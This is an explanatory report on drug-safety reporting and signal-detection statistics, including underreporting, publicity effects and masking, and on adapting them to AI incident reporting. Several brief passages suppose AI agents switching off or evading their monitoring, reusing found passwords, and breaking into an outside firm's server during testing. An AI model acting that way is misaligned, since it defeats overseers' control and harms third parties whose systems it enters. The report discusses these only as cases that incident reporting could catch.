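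A 2001 study used capture-recapture to estimate that VAERS received reports of 47% of intussusception cases after rotavirus vaccination. At that rate, the ten RotaShield reports that VAERS had by June 1999 would mean about 21 cases had occurred. If doctors had reported only 5% of those cases, VAERS would have had about one report, too few to show a pattern.

### When one product attracts more reports

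Suppose two products each harm 100 of every million users. If people report 5% of the cases for both, the regulator receives five reports per million users of each product. The comparison is correct even though 95% of the cases are missing. If people report 5% of cases for one product and 20% for the other, the regulator receives five reports and 20, and the second product looks four times worse. In general:

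ratio of report rates = ratio of true harm rates × ratio of shares reported

A regulator with only report counts cannot tell a more harmful product from one that people report more often. Unequal reporting can also hide a difference in harm. A product that harms 400 users per million, with 5% of cases reported, produces the same 20 reports per million users as one that harms 100 per million with 20% reported.

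Correcher-Martínez, Viciedo-Mata and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection*, searched the health records of about five million people in Spain's Valencia region and found 69 cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome within 42 days of a COVID-19 vaccination. The regional drug-safety centre had received 19 reports with onset in that period, or 28% of the number found in the records. It had 11 reports for 18 cases (61%) after the adenoviral vaccines made by AstraZeneca and Janssen, and eight reports for 51 cases (16%) after the mRNA vaccines made by Pfizer and Moderna.

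In the health records, the syndrome was nearly three times as common per dose after the adenoviral vaccines. The reports alone would have given a ratio of about 11. They correctly indicated that the adenoviral vaccines had the higher rate, but would have overstated the ratio almost fourfold.

Correcher-Martínez and colleagues did not check the diagnoses against patients' charts, so some of the 69 patients may not have had the syndrome. Only 35 of the 69 were hospitalized, compared with 16 of the 19 reported patients. This may be because doctors reported the worst cases, or because some of the unreported cases were coding errors. Coding errors would make reporting look less complete than it was, and if they were more common among mRNA recipients, they would also exaggerate the gap between the vaccines.

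The most likely reason for the gap is publicity. The adenoviral vaccines had caused public alarm over rare blood clots, and their product information was updated to list Guillain-Barré syndrome as a possible side effect. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs* defines the pharmacovigilance terms for several patterns of this kind. The notoriety effect is a rise in reports of an event after people learn that a drug may cause it. The spillover effect is a rise in reports for similar drugs. The Weber effect is a rise just after a drug goes on sale, followed by a decline. *Autoimmune Reporting Signals in FAERS Reports Listing COVID-19 Vaccines as Suspect Products* adds lawsuits and regulators' announcements as triggers for increased reporting.

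Official encouragement can have the same effect. During the 2009 pandemic, American health agencies printed information about VAERS on vaccination cards, and the CDC worked with neurologists to encourage reporting of Guillain-Barré syndrome. VAERS received eight times as many reports of anaphylaxis per dose for the pandemic vaccine as for seasonal influenza vaccines, but the health records show a true rate only 1.4 times as high. According to *Adverse Events Following Yellow Fever Vaccination in Older Adults in Colombia, 2024–2025*, very few reports arrived in the first months of Colombia's recent yellow fever campaign, and reports of non-serious events then rose markedly as surveillance intensified.

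A regulator of AI would face the same distortion, probably more severely. A chatbot with a famous name will draw more reports than an obscure one built on the same model, and news of a lawsuit will bring in accounts of conversations that happened a year earlier. Recording the date of each event as well as the date of its report would help the regulator distinguish publicity from a new fault. If publicity caused a burst of reports, many of the events should predate the news coverage, whereas events caused by a faulty update should start with the update. The test is not decisive, because a new fault may attract publicity within days.

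### Why people do not report

In 1976 William Inman, a British pioneer of drug-safety monitoring, described the reasons doctors fail to report as "seven deadly sins", and researchers still use a version of his list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 studies that asked health professionals about underreporting. The most common reason was ignorance, which appeared in 56 studies. It covers not knowing how or where to report and believing that only serious reactions count. Lethargy, which includes lack of time, appeared in 55, and complacency, the belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market, in 30. Diffidence, the fear of looking foolish over a suspicion, appeared in 29, and fear of a lawsuit in 19.

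These counts of studies depend on what researchers chose to ask. Only six studies recorded a lack of feedback after a report as a reason for not reporting, but in those six an average of 29% of respondents gave it. In the studies that recorded fear of lawsuits, an average of 20% did. None of the 65 studies described the people who declined to answer, who may well be the least likely to report.

Fear looks more important in a newer review, *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* (Ishaqui, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026). Of the 44 studies it covered, 13 of the 18 from high-income countries and 17 of the 26 from poorer ones found fear of legal or punitive consequences. However, its category is broader because it includes blame, damage to reputation and worries about confidentiality. Lack of access to forms or computers was mainly a problem in poorer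 countries, where 16 of 26 studies found it, compared with five of 18 in high-income ones.

Many of these reasons apply to people who use AI products. Someone who receives dangerous advice from a chatbot may not know that anybody collects such reports, may assume that one more case adds nothing, or may blame the way they phrased the question. Ignorance or shyness is unlikely to stop a developer from reporting a fault in its own model. Developers have lawyers, competitors and investors to think about, so measures that encourage users to report will do little to encourage developers.

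### What raises the number of reports

Training health professionals increases reporting, at least for a while. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) pooled five randomised trials. Education raised the odds of a report to 4.7 times those in the control groups (95% confidence interval 2.5 to 9.1). Workshops had the largest effect, with an odds ratio of 6.3. Telephone calls had an estimated odds ratio of 2.6, but they may have had no effect, since the interval ran from 0.8 to 8.7. Results varied widely between trials, so the pooled figure is a rough guide.

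The effect of workshops also faded, with the odds ratio falling from 17.0 after four months to 4.0 after eight, 3.5 after 12 and 3.1 after 16. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes an Israeli trial of posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders at one medical centre. Staff there reported 74 times as often as staff at two other centres during the programme, but the difference shrank afterwards. A ratio that large suggests that the comparison centres were reporting almost nothing, and because only one centre ran the programme, it is hard to separate the programme's effect from anything unusual about that hospital.

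Even a fivefold increase would leave most reactions unreported, since it would raise the share reported from the 6% implied by Hazell and Shakir's median to about 30%. If only some hospitals run workshops, or run them for only some drugs, reporting also becomes unequal, which makes comparisons misleading.

An AI developer can't hold reporting workshops for hundreds of millions of users, but it controls the screen where the harm often appears. A report button beside each answer would save users from having to find a form. García-Abeijon and colleagues found that obstacle in 22 studies, where an average of 37% of respondents named it. With the user's consent, the button could attach the conversation, the date and the exact model version, so that analysts would not have to reconstruct them. The developer should also ask whether anyone was hurt or nearly hurt, because a thumbs-down alone doesn't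 distinguish dangerous answers from dull ones.

Wei and Heim (2026) review reporting systems in nine American industries in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They observe that some AI developers still offer no channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was. If each company designs its own reporting channel, the one with the most visible button will draw the most reports and seem to have the most dangerous model. To compare products, a regulator would have to require every company to put the same button in the same place.

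### Who notices a harm done by AI

Patients who have a drug reaction usually know what they took, but people harmed by an AI system may not know that one was involved. Some AI incidents leave evidence only on the developer's servers. The obstacles to reporting, and the ways to estimate how many incidents go unreported, therefore depend on who can notice an incident.

| Who notices first | Example | Why no report may follow | Second source for estimating missing reports |
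|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine | The user knows of nowhere to report, or blames the question | A random sample of conversations |
| A third party | A relative finds conversations that encouraged self-harm; a firm finds an intruder on its server | The person cannot tell which system was responsible, or whether one was | Hospital, police or server records |
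| The deploying firm | A hospital finds that its AI scribe leaves out medicines | The firm fears claims from patients or a dispute with its supplier | An audit of the firm's own files |
| Only the developer | A model switches off its monitoring in an internal test | The developer fears lawsuits, bad publicity or rivals | None outside the company, unless an independent evaluator has access |

For harms that users notice, AI companies could measure underreporting better than drug regulators can. Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 200,000 conversations about medicines and find 40 with a dangerous dose, or one in 5,000. If the service handles ten million such conversations a month, about 2,000 contain the error. If users reported 60 of them, the reporting rate is 3%. A regulator could do this for each large service and adjust for different reporting rates when comparing them. The sample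 would miss harms that develop outside the conversation, and someone independent would have to draw it, since the developer has an interest in which conversations the reviewers see.

Third parties and deploying firms are harder to reach, and no single channel will cover them all. In a longer version of their paper, published in 2025, Wei and Heim describe how American aviation collects reports of aircraft striking birds and other animals. One study estimated that 91% of strikes involving commercial aircraft reached the aviation regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of reports and added details to another 7% that others had already sent. AI reporting is unlikely to come near 91%, because a bird strike is easier to recognise than harmful advice, but overlapping channels also provide the multiple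 lists that capture-recapture needs.

Incidents in a developer's own tests don't appear in overlapping lists. If an agent misbehaves in a sealed environment and only the developer's staff see the logs, there is only one list, and neither a health-record comparison nor capture-recapture can estimate how many incidents it misses. Many precursors of unprecedented harms are likely to happen this way. The number of such incidents that developers disclose is a poor guide to how many occur, and a company that discloses several may be looking harder than its rivals.

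The dates of an incident provide some information that counts of reports leave out. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside firm's server during a test on 1 March, and the developer finds the intrusion in its logs on 1 June and announces it on 12 June. The developer would meet a 15-day deadline that started at discovery, because it took only 11 days, but the server's owner would have gone 103 days without a warning. The delay before discovery depends on how well the developer monitors its systems, and the delay after discovery depends on its willingness to disclose. A deadline that starts when the company learns of an event, as in the drug rules, limits only the second delay, so a developer that rarely reads its logs will rarely face a deadline.

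An AI incident record should contain the dates of the event, its discovery and its disclosure, and what prompted the disclosure. If most disclosures follow a victim's complaint or a journalist's question, incidents that no outsider noticed are probably going unreported. If developers regularly disclose faults that nobody else had seen, there is less reason to suspect that many incidents are missing.

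### Penalties, protection and confidentiality

Efforts to get companies to report incidents face a conflict between learning and blame. Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting systems that help an industry learn from past events and systems that hold companies responsible for them. One system could in principle do both, but they found this rare because the two aims call for opposite designs. A company will not voluntarily report its own mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

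**Mandates with penalties** are drug regulators' main tool for getting companies to report, and there is evidence that they change behaviour in other fields. Wei and Heim cite a study of American state laws that require firms to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because firms took more care. The study also found that where states exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report them even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13% where states closed this loophole. Car manufacturers responded to vague rules on reporting defects by denying that the defects were related to safety, and one later recalled cars for the same faults.

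A penalty for not reporting works only if the regulator can find out that a company failed to report. It can find out when a patient has died or when a breached firm has its own records. For events that only the developer can see, a mandate would also have to require developers to keep logs and let outsiders inspect a sample of them.

**Protection from liability** removes one reason people don't report incidents. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians thought they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. The survey measured intentions, and trials of training give better evidence of what doctors do. Without any protection, firms that have to report incidents may write less down, which would damage their own investigations as well as the regulator's. But broad immunity would deny compensation to people harmed by an AI system. A narrower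 rule could keep the report out of court while letting victims sue using chat logs, medical records and testimony. Failure to report could still carry a fine.

Since 1975, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report errors and near misses confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. NASA removes the names, and with certain exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports. The Federal Railroad Administration copied it, with NASA again running the system, but only 23 of about 800 American railroads joined, and some left because they thought it ineffective.

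Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would behave more like airlines than like railroads. Developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of aviation's other voluntary programmes depend on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. An AI incident may also involve a hospital, a software supplier and a developer, whereas those involved in an aviation incident mostly belong to one industry, which was already consulting with its regulator before the ASRS began.

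An AI version of aviation's reporting system would be more likely to work if individual employees could report without their company's consent. An engineer who sees a model evade its monitoring knows something the regulator cannot learn from users or victims, and has more to fear from an employer than from a fine. A technical body with no power to punish could collect the reports, as NASA does in aviation. The system would particularly suit near misses, which leave the company no victim to compensate and give the regulator little reason to impose a penalty.

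However, if reports are confidential and the administrator removes the names, outsiders can learn that agents sometimes find and use old passwords, but they cannot tell whose agents do it most often or whether three reports describe the same event. Regulators would still need named reports from developers to compare products and to order a particular company to fix a fault.

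## Screening large numbers of drug reports for unusual patterns

The FDA receives too many drug reports for anybody to check them all for every possible side effect, so computers first pick out the drug-event pairs that people report unusually often. The calculation is simple, but its result depends on how staff clean the reports, which other products are in the database and where analysts set the threshold for a closer look.

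### Counting each patient once

The patient, the doctor and the manufacturer may each report the same illness. If the patient was taking three drugs, three manufacturers may each report the case. When a doctor publishes a case in a journal, several companies that sell the drug may each report it.

Duplicate reports distort results most when the numbers are small. Several screening rules require at least three reports of a drug-event pair before flagging it. If two patients' cases are each reported twice, the pair has four reports and meets that minimum. A few dozen duplicates make little difference to a pair with 4,000 reports. If every case in the database were reported exactly twice, the ratios that analysts use would stay the same, but they would look more certain than they are.

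Reports usually omit names for privacy reasons, so staff have to find duplicates by comparing details such as age, sex, dates, drugs and symptoms. If two 70-year-old women fainted after the same vaccine at the same clinic on the same day, staff may mistake their reports for duplicates and delete a real case. They may also count one reaction twice if a man and his doctor report different start dates for it. Staff can often settle the matter by reading the written accounts.

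### Choosing which term to count

MedDRA, the vocabulary that coders use for adverse events, has five levels. The lowest contains phrases close to what reporters write, such as "telescoped bowel", and the next contains "preferred terms", which are single medical concepts. The top three levels sort these terms into progressively broader groups, up to whole organ systems.

The choice of level can make a signal appear or disappear. Suppose a database of 1,000,000 reports includes 2,000 for one drug. Two of those reports have the preferred term "Bell's palsy", a weakness on one side of the face, and two have "Facial paralysis". Each term appears in 100 reports across the whole database, so the drug would have about 0.2 reports of each if it were no different from the rest. Neither term reaches the minimum of three reports. Counted together, they give four reports, ten times the expected 0.4.

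If analysts instead counted all nervous-system disorders together, the signal would disappear. Suppose 100,000 reports in the database mention such a disorder, and the drug would be expected to account for 200 of them but accounts for 204. That total includes the four cases of facial weakness, but the ratio of reported to expected cases is only 1.02.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) recommends screening by preferred term, because studies have found that this level performs well and no standard group of terms has done better. It allows analysts to combine terms that are effectively synonyms, such as Bell's palsy and facial paralysis, if a person reporting on a single patient without a specialist's opinion might not be able to decide between them. It also suggests concentrating on a list of medically important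 events, so that reviewers don't spend their time on minor ones such as headaches.

### What software does

Much of this preparation is reading and sorting, so it is an obvious candidate for automation. Two FDA officials reviewed the state of the art in early 2022, before the current generation of language models, in *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022). They compared programs by F1 score, which combines the share of true items a program finds with the share of its choices that are correct. A perfect program scores 1.0, and a program that finds three-quarters of the true items and makes correct choices three-quarters of the time scores 0.75.

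In one industry test, programs scored 0.91 at identifying the reporter's occupation but only 0.36 at finding the sentence that described the adverse event. Another program scored between 0.76 and 0.79 at judging whether an event was serious. The FDA's first attempt, which picked out possible cases of anaphylaxis after the 2009 H1N1 vaccine, scored 0.758 against human experts. Programs scored above 0.80 at recognising reports with too little information to assess.

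Ball and Dal Pan concluded that software could save time but that people had to check its output. They thought full automation would need a score close to 1.0, particularly where an error could cause the FDA to miss a safety problem. At the time, the FDA routinely used software to extract simple facts, such as a patient's age, from written accounts. It was still integrating software to find and remove duplicate reports by reading both the form and the narrative.

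Automation has since become more common. Drug Safety Matters, the podcast of the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which maintains the World Health Organization's VigiBase, describes artificial intelligence as already part of drug-safety work, from processing cases to detecting signals. The final CIOMS report, published in December 2025, includes worked examples of language models that extract data from case reports, programs that find duplicates, a translation assistant, and a method for dismissing false signals.

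The guidance still requires human oversight in proportion to the risk. A wrong translation of a report about dry mouth does little harm, but a program that wrongly merges two reports of liver failure could delay a warning, so it needs more checking. The CIOMS draft distinguishes a "human in the loop", where a person and a machine reach a decision together, from a "human on the loop", where the machine decides and a person checks the result. The draft also cautions that people tend to overestimate new technologies at first.

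### Comparing reports with reports

Regulators would ideally calculate the share of a drug's users who were harmed. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains that they usually don't know how many people took the drug, so disproportionality analysis uses the other reports in the database as a comparison.

Suppose a database has 1,000,000 reports. Of these, 2,000 concern drug X, 5,000 concern event Y, and 40 concern both. Analysts arrange the counts in a two-by-two table.

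| | Reports with event Y | Reports without event Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | a = 40 | b = 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 4,960 | d = 993,040 | 998,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | N = 1,000,000 |

If drug X and event Y had no connection, event Y would appear in the same share of drug X's reports as in the whole database, which is 5,000 in 1,000,000, or 0.5%. The expected number of reports, E, is 0.5% of drug X's 2,000 reports, or 10. The database contains 40, four times as many.

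Four measures express this excess in different ways.

| Measure | Formula | Result for drug X | Common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional reporting ratio (PRR) | [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] | 0.02 ÷ 0.00497 = 4.0 | Lower 95% bound above 1, with at least 3 reports |
| Reporting odds ratio (ROR) | (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) | 4.1 | Lower 95% bound above 1, with at least 3 or 5 reports |
| Information component (IC) | log2[(a + 0.5) ÷ (E + 0.5)] | log2(40.5 ÷ 10.5) = 1.9 | Lower 95% bound (IC025) above 0 |
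| Empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) | Observed ÷ expected, adjusted with a pattern fitted to the whole database | Somewhat below 4; the exact figure depends on the other pairs | Lower 90% bound (EB05) above 2, or above 1 for a more sensitive search |

The PRR compares two proportions, and the ROR compares two odds. The two ratios are almost equal here because event Y appears in only a small share of reports. The IC is on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means as many reports as expected, 1 means twice as many and 2 means four times as many.

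Most rules use the lower end of a confidence interval, because a ratio based on a few reports could easily be due to chance. For the ROR, analysts take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and convert the results back to ratios. In the example, the square root is 0.16, which gives a range from 3.0 to 5.6. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smallest of the four counts, because 1/40 is 0.025 and the other three fractions total less than 0.001. Drug X passes easily, so analysts record a "signal of disproportionate reporting" and a clinician reads the 40 reports.

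Different organisations prefer different measures, largely for historical reasons. The European Medicines Agency screens EudraVigilance, the European Union's database, with the ROR, and its staff set out the calculation in a supplement to *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues). An earlier study by the agency used the PRR and counted a pair as a signal if the lower bound was above 1 and there were at least three reports. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the same rule, with five reports as a stricter alternative. An older British rule used the PRR itself rather than its lower bound, and required a PRR of at least 2, at least three reports and a chi-squared statistic (a test of whether the excess could be due to chance) of at least 4.

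The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses the IC for VigiBase. According to an FDA white paper on data mining, the agency's drug, biologics and food centres routinely use the Multi-item Gamma Poisson Shrinker, which produces the EBGM.

The measures also use different baselines for the expected number of reports. The PRR and ROR compare drug X with all other drugs, while the IC and EBGM compare it with the whole database, including drug X itself. This rarely matters except when one product accounts for a large share of all reports of an event.

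### Why one surprising report is not enough

If another drug appears in 100 of a database's 1,000,000 reports, and a rare event also appears in 100, the expected number of reports mentioning both is 0.01. A single such report is 100 times the expected number. Drug X's ratio was only 4, but almost everyone would be more worried about drug X.

A ratio of 100 can easily occur by chance, because a large database contains millions of possible pairs. If a million pairs each have an expected count of 0.01, about 10,000 of them will have at least one report by chance, and therefore a ratio of at least 100. A list sorted by raw ratio would put these pairs above nearly every real problem.

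The usual confidence interval is unreliable when there are very few reports. For a single report, the ROR formula gives a lower bound of about 14, far above 1. Rules based on the PRR or ROR therefore need a separate minimum number of reports.

The IC and EBGM handle this problem with shrinkage, which pulls a ratio towards 1 when there is little evidence for it. The IC does this by adding 0.5 to both the observed and the expected count. This barely changes the ratio for drug X, which goes from 40 ÷ 10 = 4 to 40.5 ÷ 10.5 = 3.9, but it reduces the ratio for the single report from 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 to 1.5 ÷ 0.51 = 2.9. The table shows how the IC changes as reports accumulate.

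| Observed reports | Expected reports | Raw ratio | IC | Lower bound of IC | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 1.6 | −2.2 | No |
| 2 | 0.01 | 200 | 2.3 | −0.3 | No |
| 3 | 0.01 | 300 | 2.8 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 40 | 10 | 4 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2,275 | 564 | 4 | 2.0 | 1.95 | Yes |

Even for an event this rare, the IC does not flag the pair until the third report. By then chance is an unlikely explanation, since fewer than one in a million such pairs would have three reports by accident.

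The last row is a real case. *Potential association of cluster headache with certain COVID‐19 vaccines* found 2,275 reports in VigiBase of cluster headache, a severe pain around one eye, after COVID-19 vaccination, compared with 564 expected. The ratio is almost the same as drug X's, but the lower bound is much closer to the IC because there are far more reports. The lower bound also varied by brand, from 3.05 for AstraZeneca's vaccine, which means at least eight times the expected number of reports, to 0.05 for Janssen's, which only just counts as a signal.

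The EBGM uses the same idea but does not fix the amount of shrinkage in advance. The program first estimates how the ratios for all pairs in the database are spread, with most close to 1 and a few much higher. It then combines that pattern with the evidence for each pair. The ratio for a pair with hundreds of reports barely changes, while the ratio for a pair with one report moves close to the typical value. EB05 is the value that the true ratio has a 95% chance of exceeding, so if it is above 2, analysts can be fairly confident that people report the pair at least twice as often as expected. They can't be confident that the drug is responsible, because the statistics account only for chance.

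Shrinkage can hide a new and serious side effect, because the first report of one looks like a coincidence. For such cases, regulators rely on their list of designated medical events.

### How one drug can hide another's signal

Disproportionality analysis assumes that the other reports in the database represent what is normal. This assumption fails if one product accounts for a very large number of reports of the same event.

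Suppose that in the same database, drug X has only eight reports of event Y among its 2,000. Drug Z has 100,000 reports, of which 4,000 mention event Y, and no report mentions both drugs. Event Y appears in 0.4% of drug X's reports. Among all other products, including drug Z, it appears in 4,992 of 998,000 reports, or 0.5%. Drug X's PRR is 0.8, so event Y seems slightly less common than normal among the drug's reports.

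Without drug Z, the database has 900,000 reports, of which 1,000 are of event Y. The event now makes up 992 of the 898,000 reports for drugs other than X, or 0.11%. Drug X's PRR rises to 3.6, with a lower bound of 1.8, and the drug becomes a signal. Its eight reports of the event are unchanged, but drug Z's 4,000 had been masking them.

The opposite can also happen. If a new product attracts 500,000 reports and none mention event Y, Y makes up a smaller share of all reports, and every other drug linked to Y looks more suspicious.

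*Signaling COVID-19 Vaccine Adverse Events* (Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues, 2022) examined all 1,599,958 reports in VAERS from 1990 to 1 October 2021. Almost half, 778,681, concerned a COVID-19 vaccine, although those vaccines had been in use for less than a year. The paper compared the EBGM with a regression method that estimates the effect of each vaccine on an event while adjusting for the others.

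Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, shows how the source of masking can change. In May 2021 the main source was three smallpox vaccines, which can also cause myocarditis. Excluding their reports raised the PRR for myocarditis from 0.8 to 1.34 for Moderna's vaccine and from 1.44 to 2.48 for Pfizer's.

By October, Pfizer's vaccine had 3,515 reports of myocarditis and had become the strongest masker. Moderna's PRR was 1.2, but it rose to 4.98 when the analysts removed the Pfizer reports and to 8.14 when they also removed the smallpox reports. Because the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines shared this side effect, each had made the other's reports look normal. Moderna's EBGM rose less, from 1.32 to 2.4, because the EBGM compares a vaccine with the whole database, including the vaccine's own reports, and Moderna's made up most of the remaining myocarditis reports.

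The largest effect was for shingles. The EBGM for shingles after Pfizer's vaccine averaged 0.44 over the period, or less than half the expected number of reports, even though there were 5,637 by October. The adjusted score averaged 1.23. Shingles vaccines probably caused this effect, since people who report a problem with one often mention shingles.

Six of the eight researchers worked for companies, five of them at Oracle, and they used Oracle's software for the comparison. They chose the seven events partly because these showed strong masking, so the results indicate how severe masking can be but not how often it occurs. They found that masking was rare among all possible pairs of vaccines and events, but much more likely for COVID-19 vaccines. They pointed out that regulators have other ways to find signals and may still detect a masked one.

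Removing the masking product's reports works when analysts know which product it is, but a large database has too many combinations of products and events to check each one this way. Regression makes the adjustment automatically, but has difficulty when people often take two products together. If most reports of an event mention both products, analysts cannot tell from the data which one caused it, and regression lowers both scores to reflect the uncertainty. The adjusted scores in VAERS also fluctuated more than the EBGM.

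A large volume of reports also makes a negative result harder to interpret. *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* describes a search that found no disproportionate reporting of corneal transplant rejection after AstraZeneca's vaccine. The paper's assessment was cautious because analysts had little experience using these methods when so many reports were arriving, and people may also report events differently at such times.

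### How well screening works

To test a screening method, researchers take a reference set of adverse reactions that regulators have already confirmed. They apply the method to old reports and check whether, and when, it would have flagged each reaction. The European Medicines Agency's guidance uses three measures: sensitivity (the share of real reactions flagged), precision (the share of flags that are real reactions) and the time it takes to produce the first flag.

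An example with invented numbers shows the trade-off between sensitivity and precision. Suppose that 10,000 drug-event pairs have at least three reports, and 200 of them are real but unrecognised reactions. A low threshold flags 100 of the 200, along with 5% of the other 9,800, or 490. Clinicians must review 590 pairs, of which 17% are real. A higher threshold flags 80 real reactions and 2% of the others, or 196. Clinicians then review only 276 pairs, of which 29% are real, but the screen misses 20 real reactions that the lower threshold flags.

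According to the guidance, the threshold matters much more than the measure, since the PRR, ROR, IC and EBGM can all achieve similar results with suitable thresholds. It favours a lower confidence bound above 1 and advises against requiring a higher ratio, because a drug that raises the risk of a common illness by 30% will never have a high ratio. If there are too many false alarms, it advises raising the minimum number of reports instead.

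Screening tends to become less precise the longer a drug has been on sale, so the guidance suggests that regulators could spend less effort on older drugs. In large international databases, searching separately by age group or region worked better than searching all the reports together. For example, a drug for elderly patients will seem to cause heart attacks if analysts compare it with children's medicines. Comparing reports only among elderly patients avoids this. In a small database, though, splitting the reports may leave too few in each group. The European Medicines Agency's *Signal management* page says the agency will update its wider guidance to match a revised EU regulation.

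An FDA study compared data mining with the work of the agency's own staff, using 23 signals of medication errors, such as patients receiving the wrong dose, that staff had logged. With a threshold of EB05 above 2, data mining identified 16 of the 23 (70%): 12 before or during the quarter in which staff logged them, and four afterwards.

With so few signals, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 84%. The study started from signals that staff had found, so it can't show how many real problems screening would have found that staff missed, and it doesn't count false alarms. It does show that a regulator relying on that threshold alone would have missed almost a third of the problems its staff knew about.

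European evidence is more favourable. Applied Clinical Trials' *EudraVigilance signal detection methods help detect drug safety issues earlier* reports on a European Medicines Agency study of drugs authorised for the whole EU. The study found that statistical screening added substantially to routine methods, such as trials and companies' periodic reports, and that using both detected problems earliest.

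All these tests share some weaknesses. The reference set contains only known reactions, which may be easier to find than undiscovered ones. Some "false alarms" may be real reactions that nobody has confirmed yet. Doctors may report a reaction more often once it appears on a drug's label, so researchers have to exclude later reports or the method will seem better than it is. For these reasons, the European guidance recommends using the figures only to compare methods on the same database at the same time.

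Screening is also slow to pick up a sudden change, because it usually counts all the reports a product has ever received. Suppose a drug has had ten reports of an event in ten years, exactly the expected number, and a contaminated batch then causes ten more in a month. The cumulative ratio only doubles, although reports are arriving about 120 times as fast. The guidance suggests tracking the number of reports over time to catch manufacturing faults, new patterns of abuse and changes in how doctors use a drug. It warns that publicity, seasonal vaccination and duplicates can also cause a jump, and that researchers have done little to test the approach.

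### Why a ratio of reports is not a risk

The PRR is calculated from reports, not patients, so a PRR of 4 does not mean that patients who take drug X are four times as likely to suffer event Y. Reports of the drug's other side effects also change the result. Suppose a new coating stops the pill from causing nausea. If the total number of reports for drug X falls from 2,000 to 1,000 while the 40 reports of event Y remain, the PRR doubles to 8, even though the risk of event Y is the same.

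A very dangerous drug could also have ratios close to 1. If it made every kind of illness ten times as common, each kind would still make up its usual share of the drug's reports.

One advantage of comparing shares instead of numbers of reports is that an event's share of a drug's reports stays the same when publicity increases reports of every event equally. If people report everything about a famous drug four times as often, its 40 reports of event Y become 160 and its total rises from 2,000 to 8,000, so the share is still 2%. The advantage disappears if publicity increases reports of only one event.

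Ratios from reports tend to be higher where controlled studies find a higher risk, according to the European guidance, but the relationship is loose. In the VAERS analysis by Harpaz and colleagues, two of the highest adjusted scores were for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, at 7.2 for Pfizer's vaccine and 7.1 for Moderna's. The controlled studies they cite found no increased risk after either vaccine. The scores may be high because an emergency rule required clinicians to report every serious event, which would raise the share of serious illnesses among those vaccines' reports.

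Appendicitis after Pfizer's vaccine had the highest score, 7.6, but a large study estimated that vaccinated people were only 1.4 times as likely to get it as unvaccinated people. Myocarditis, which both vaccines' labels now list as a risk, scored 5.4 for Pfizer's vaccine and 4.4 for Moderna's. A regulator who ranked the three by score would have put myocarditis last, even though it has the clearest link to the vaccines.

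## Applying the same screening to AI systems

To fill in a two-by-two table for an AI system, an analyst must know which product each report concerns, whether it describes the event in question, and which other reports to compare it with. Drug regulators can rely on approved product names, MedDRA codes and reports on thousands of unrelated medicines in the same database. AI regulators have no settled equivalent of any of these.

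### Which product a report concerns

A drug's name normally refers to the same substance from month to month, but the model behind a chatbot's name can change. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses figures from OpenAI to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave an undesirable answer in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The estimates are 60% up to July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They are rough, because OpenAI graded its own models and published nothing on those before GPT-4o. An analyst who counts all of 2025's reports under "ChatGPT" is still combining at least three products, and by these estimates the worst was about seven times as likely as the best to give a bad answer in such conversations.

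One model can also run inside many applications. The model is like a drug's active ingredient, and each application is like a finished medicine that combines it with other ingredients. If a pharmacy app and a fitness app built on the same model both attract reports of invented doses, the model is the likely cause. If only the fitness app does, the cause is probably its instructions or a tool it uses. An analyst can tell these cases apart only if each report names both the model and the application.

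An AI incident report should record at least the exact model version, the application, the tools the system could use (such as web search, a code interpreter or access to email) and the date of the event. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found that existing templates cover different parts of this information. The European Commission's template has fields for a database number, a serial or batch number and software versions. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) template focuses on how people were using the system, how much autonomy it had and whether several systems were involved.

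Few users know which model version answered them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies keep a dated log of model updates, fine-tuning, and changes to safety filters and tool access. A developer could then work out the version from the application and the time. The log would have to cover individual accounts, because companies often release an update to some users before others.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares four public collections of AI incidents and finds that none requires a record of how an agent failed. Only the AI Incident Database has optional fields for part of this information.

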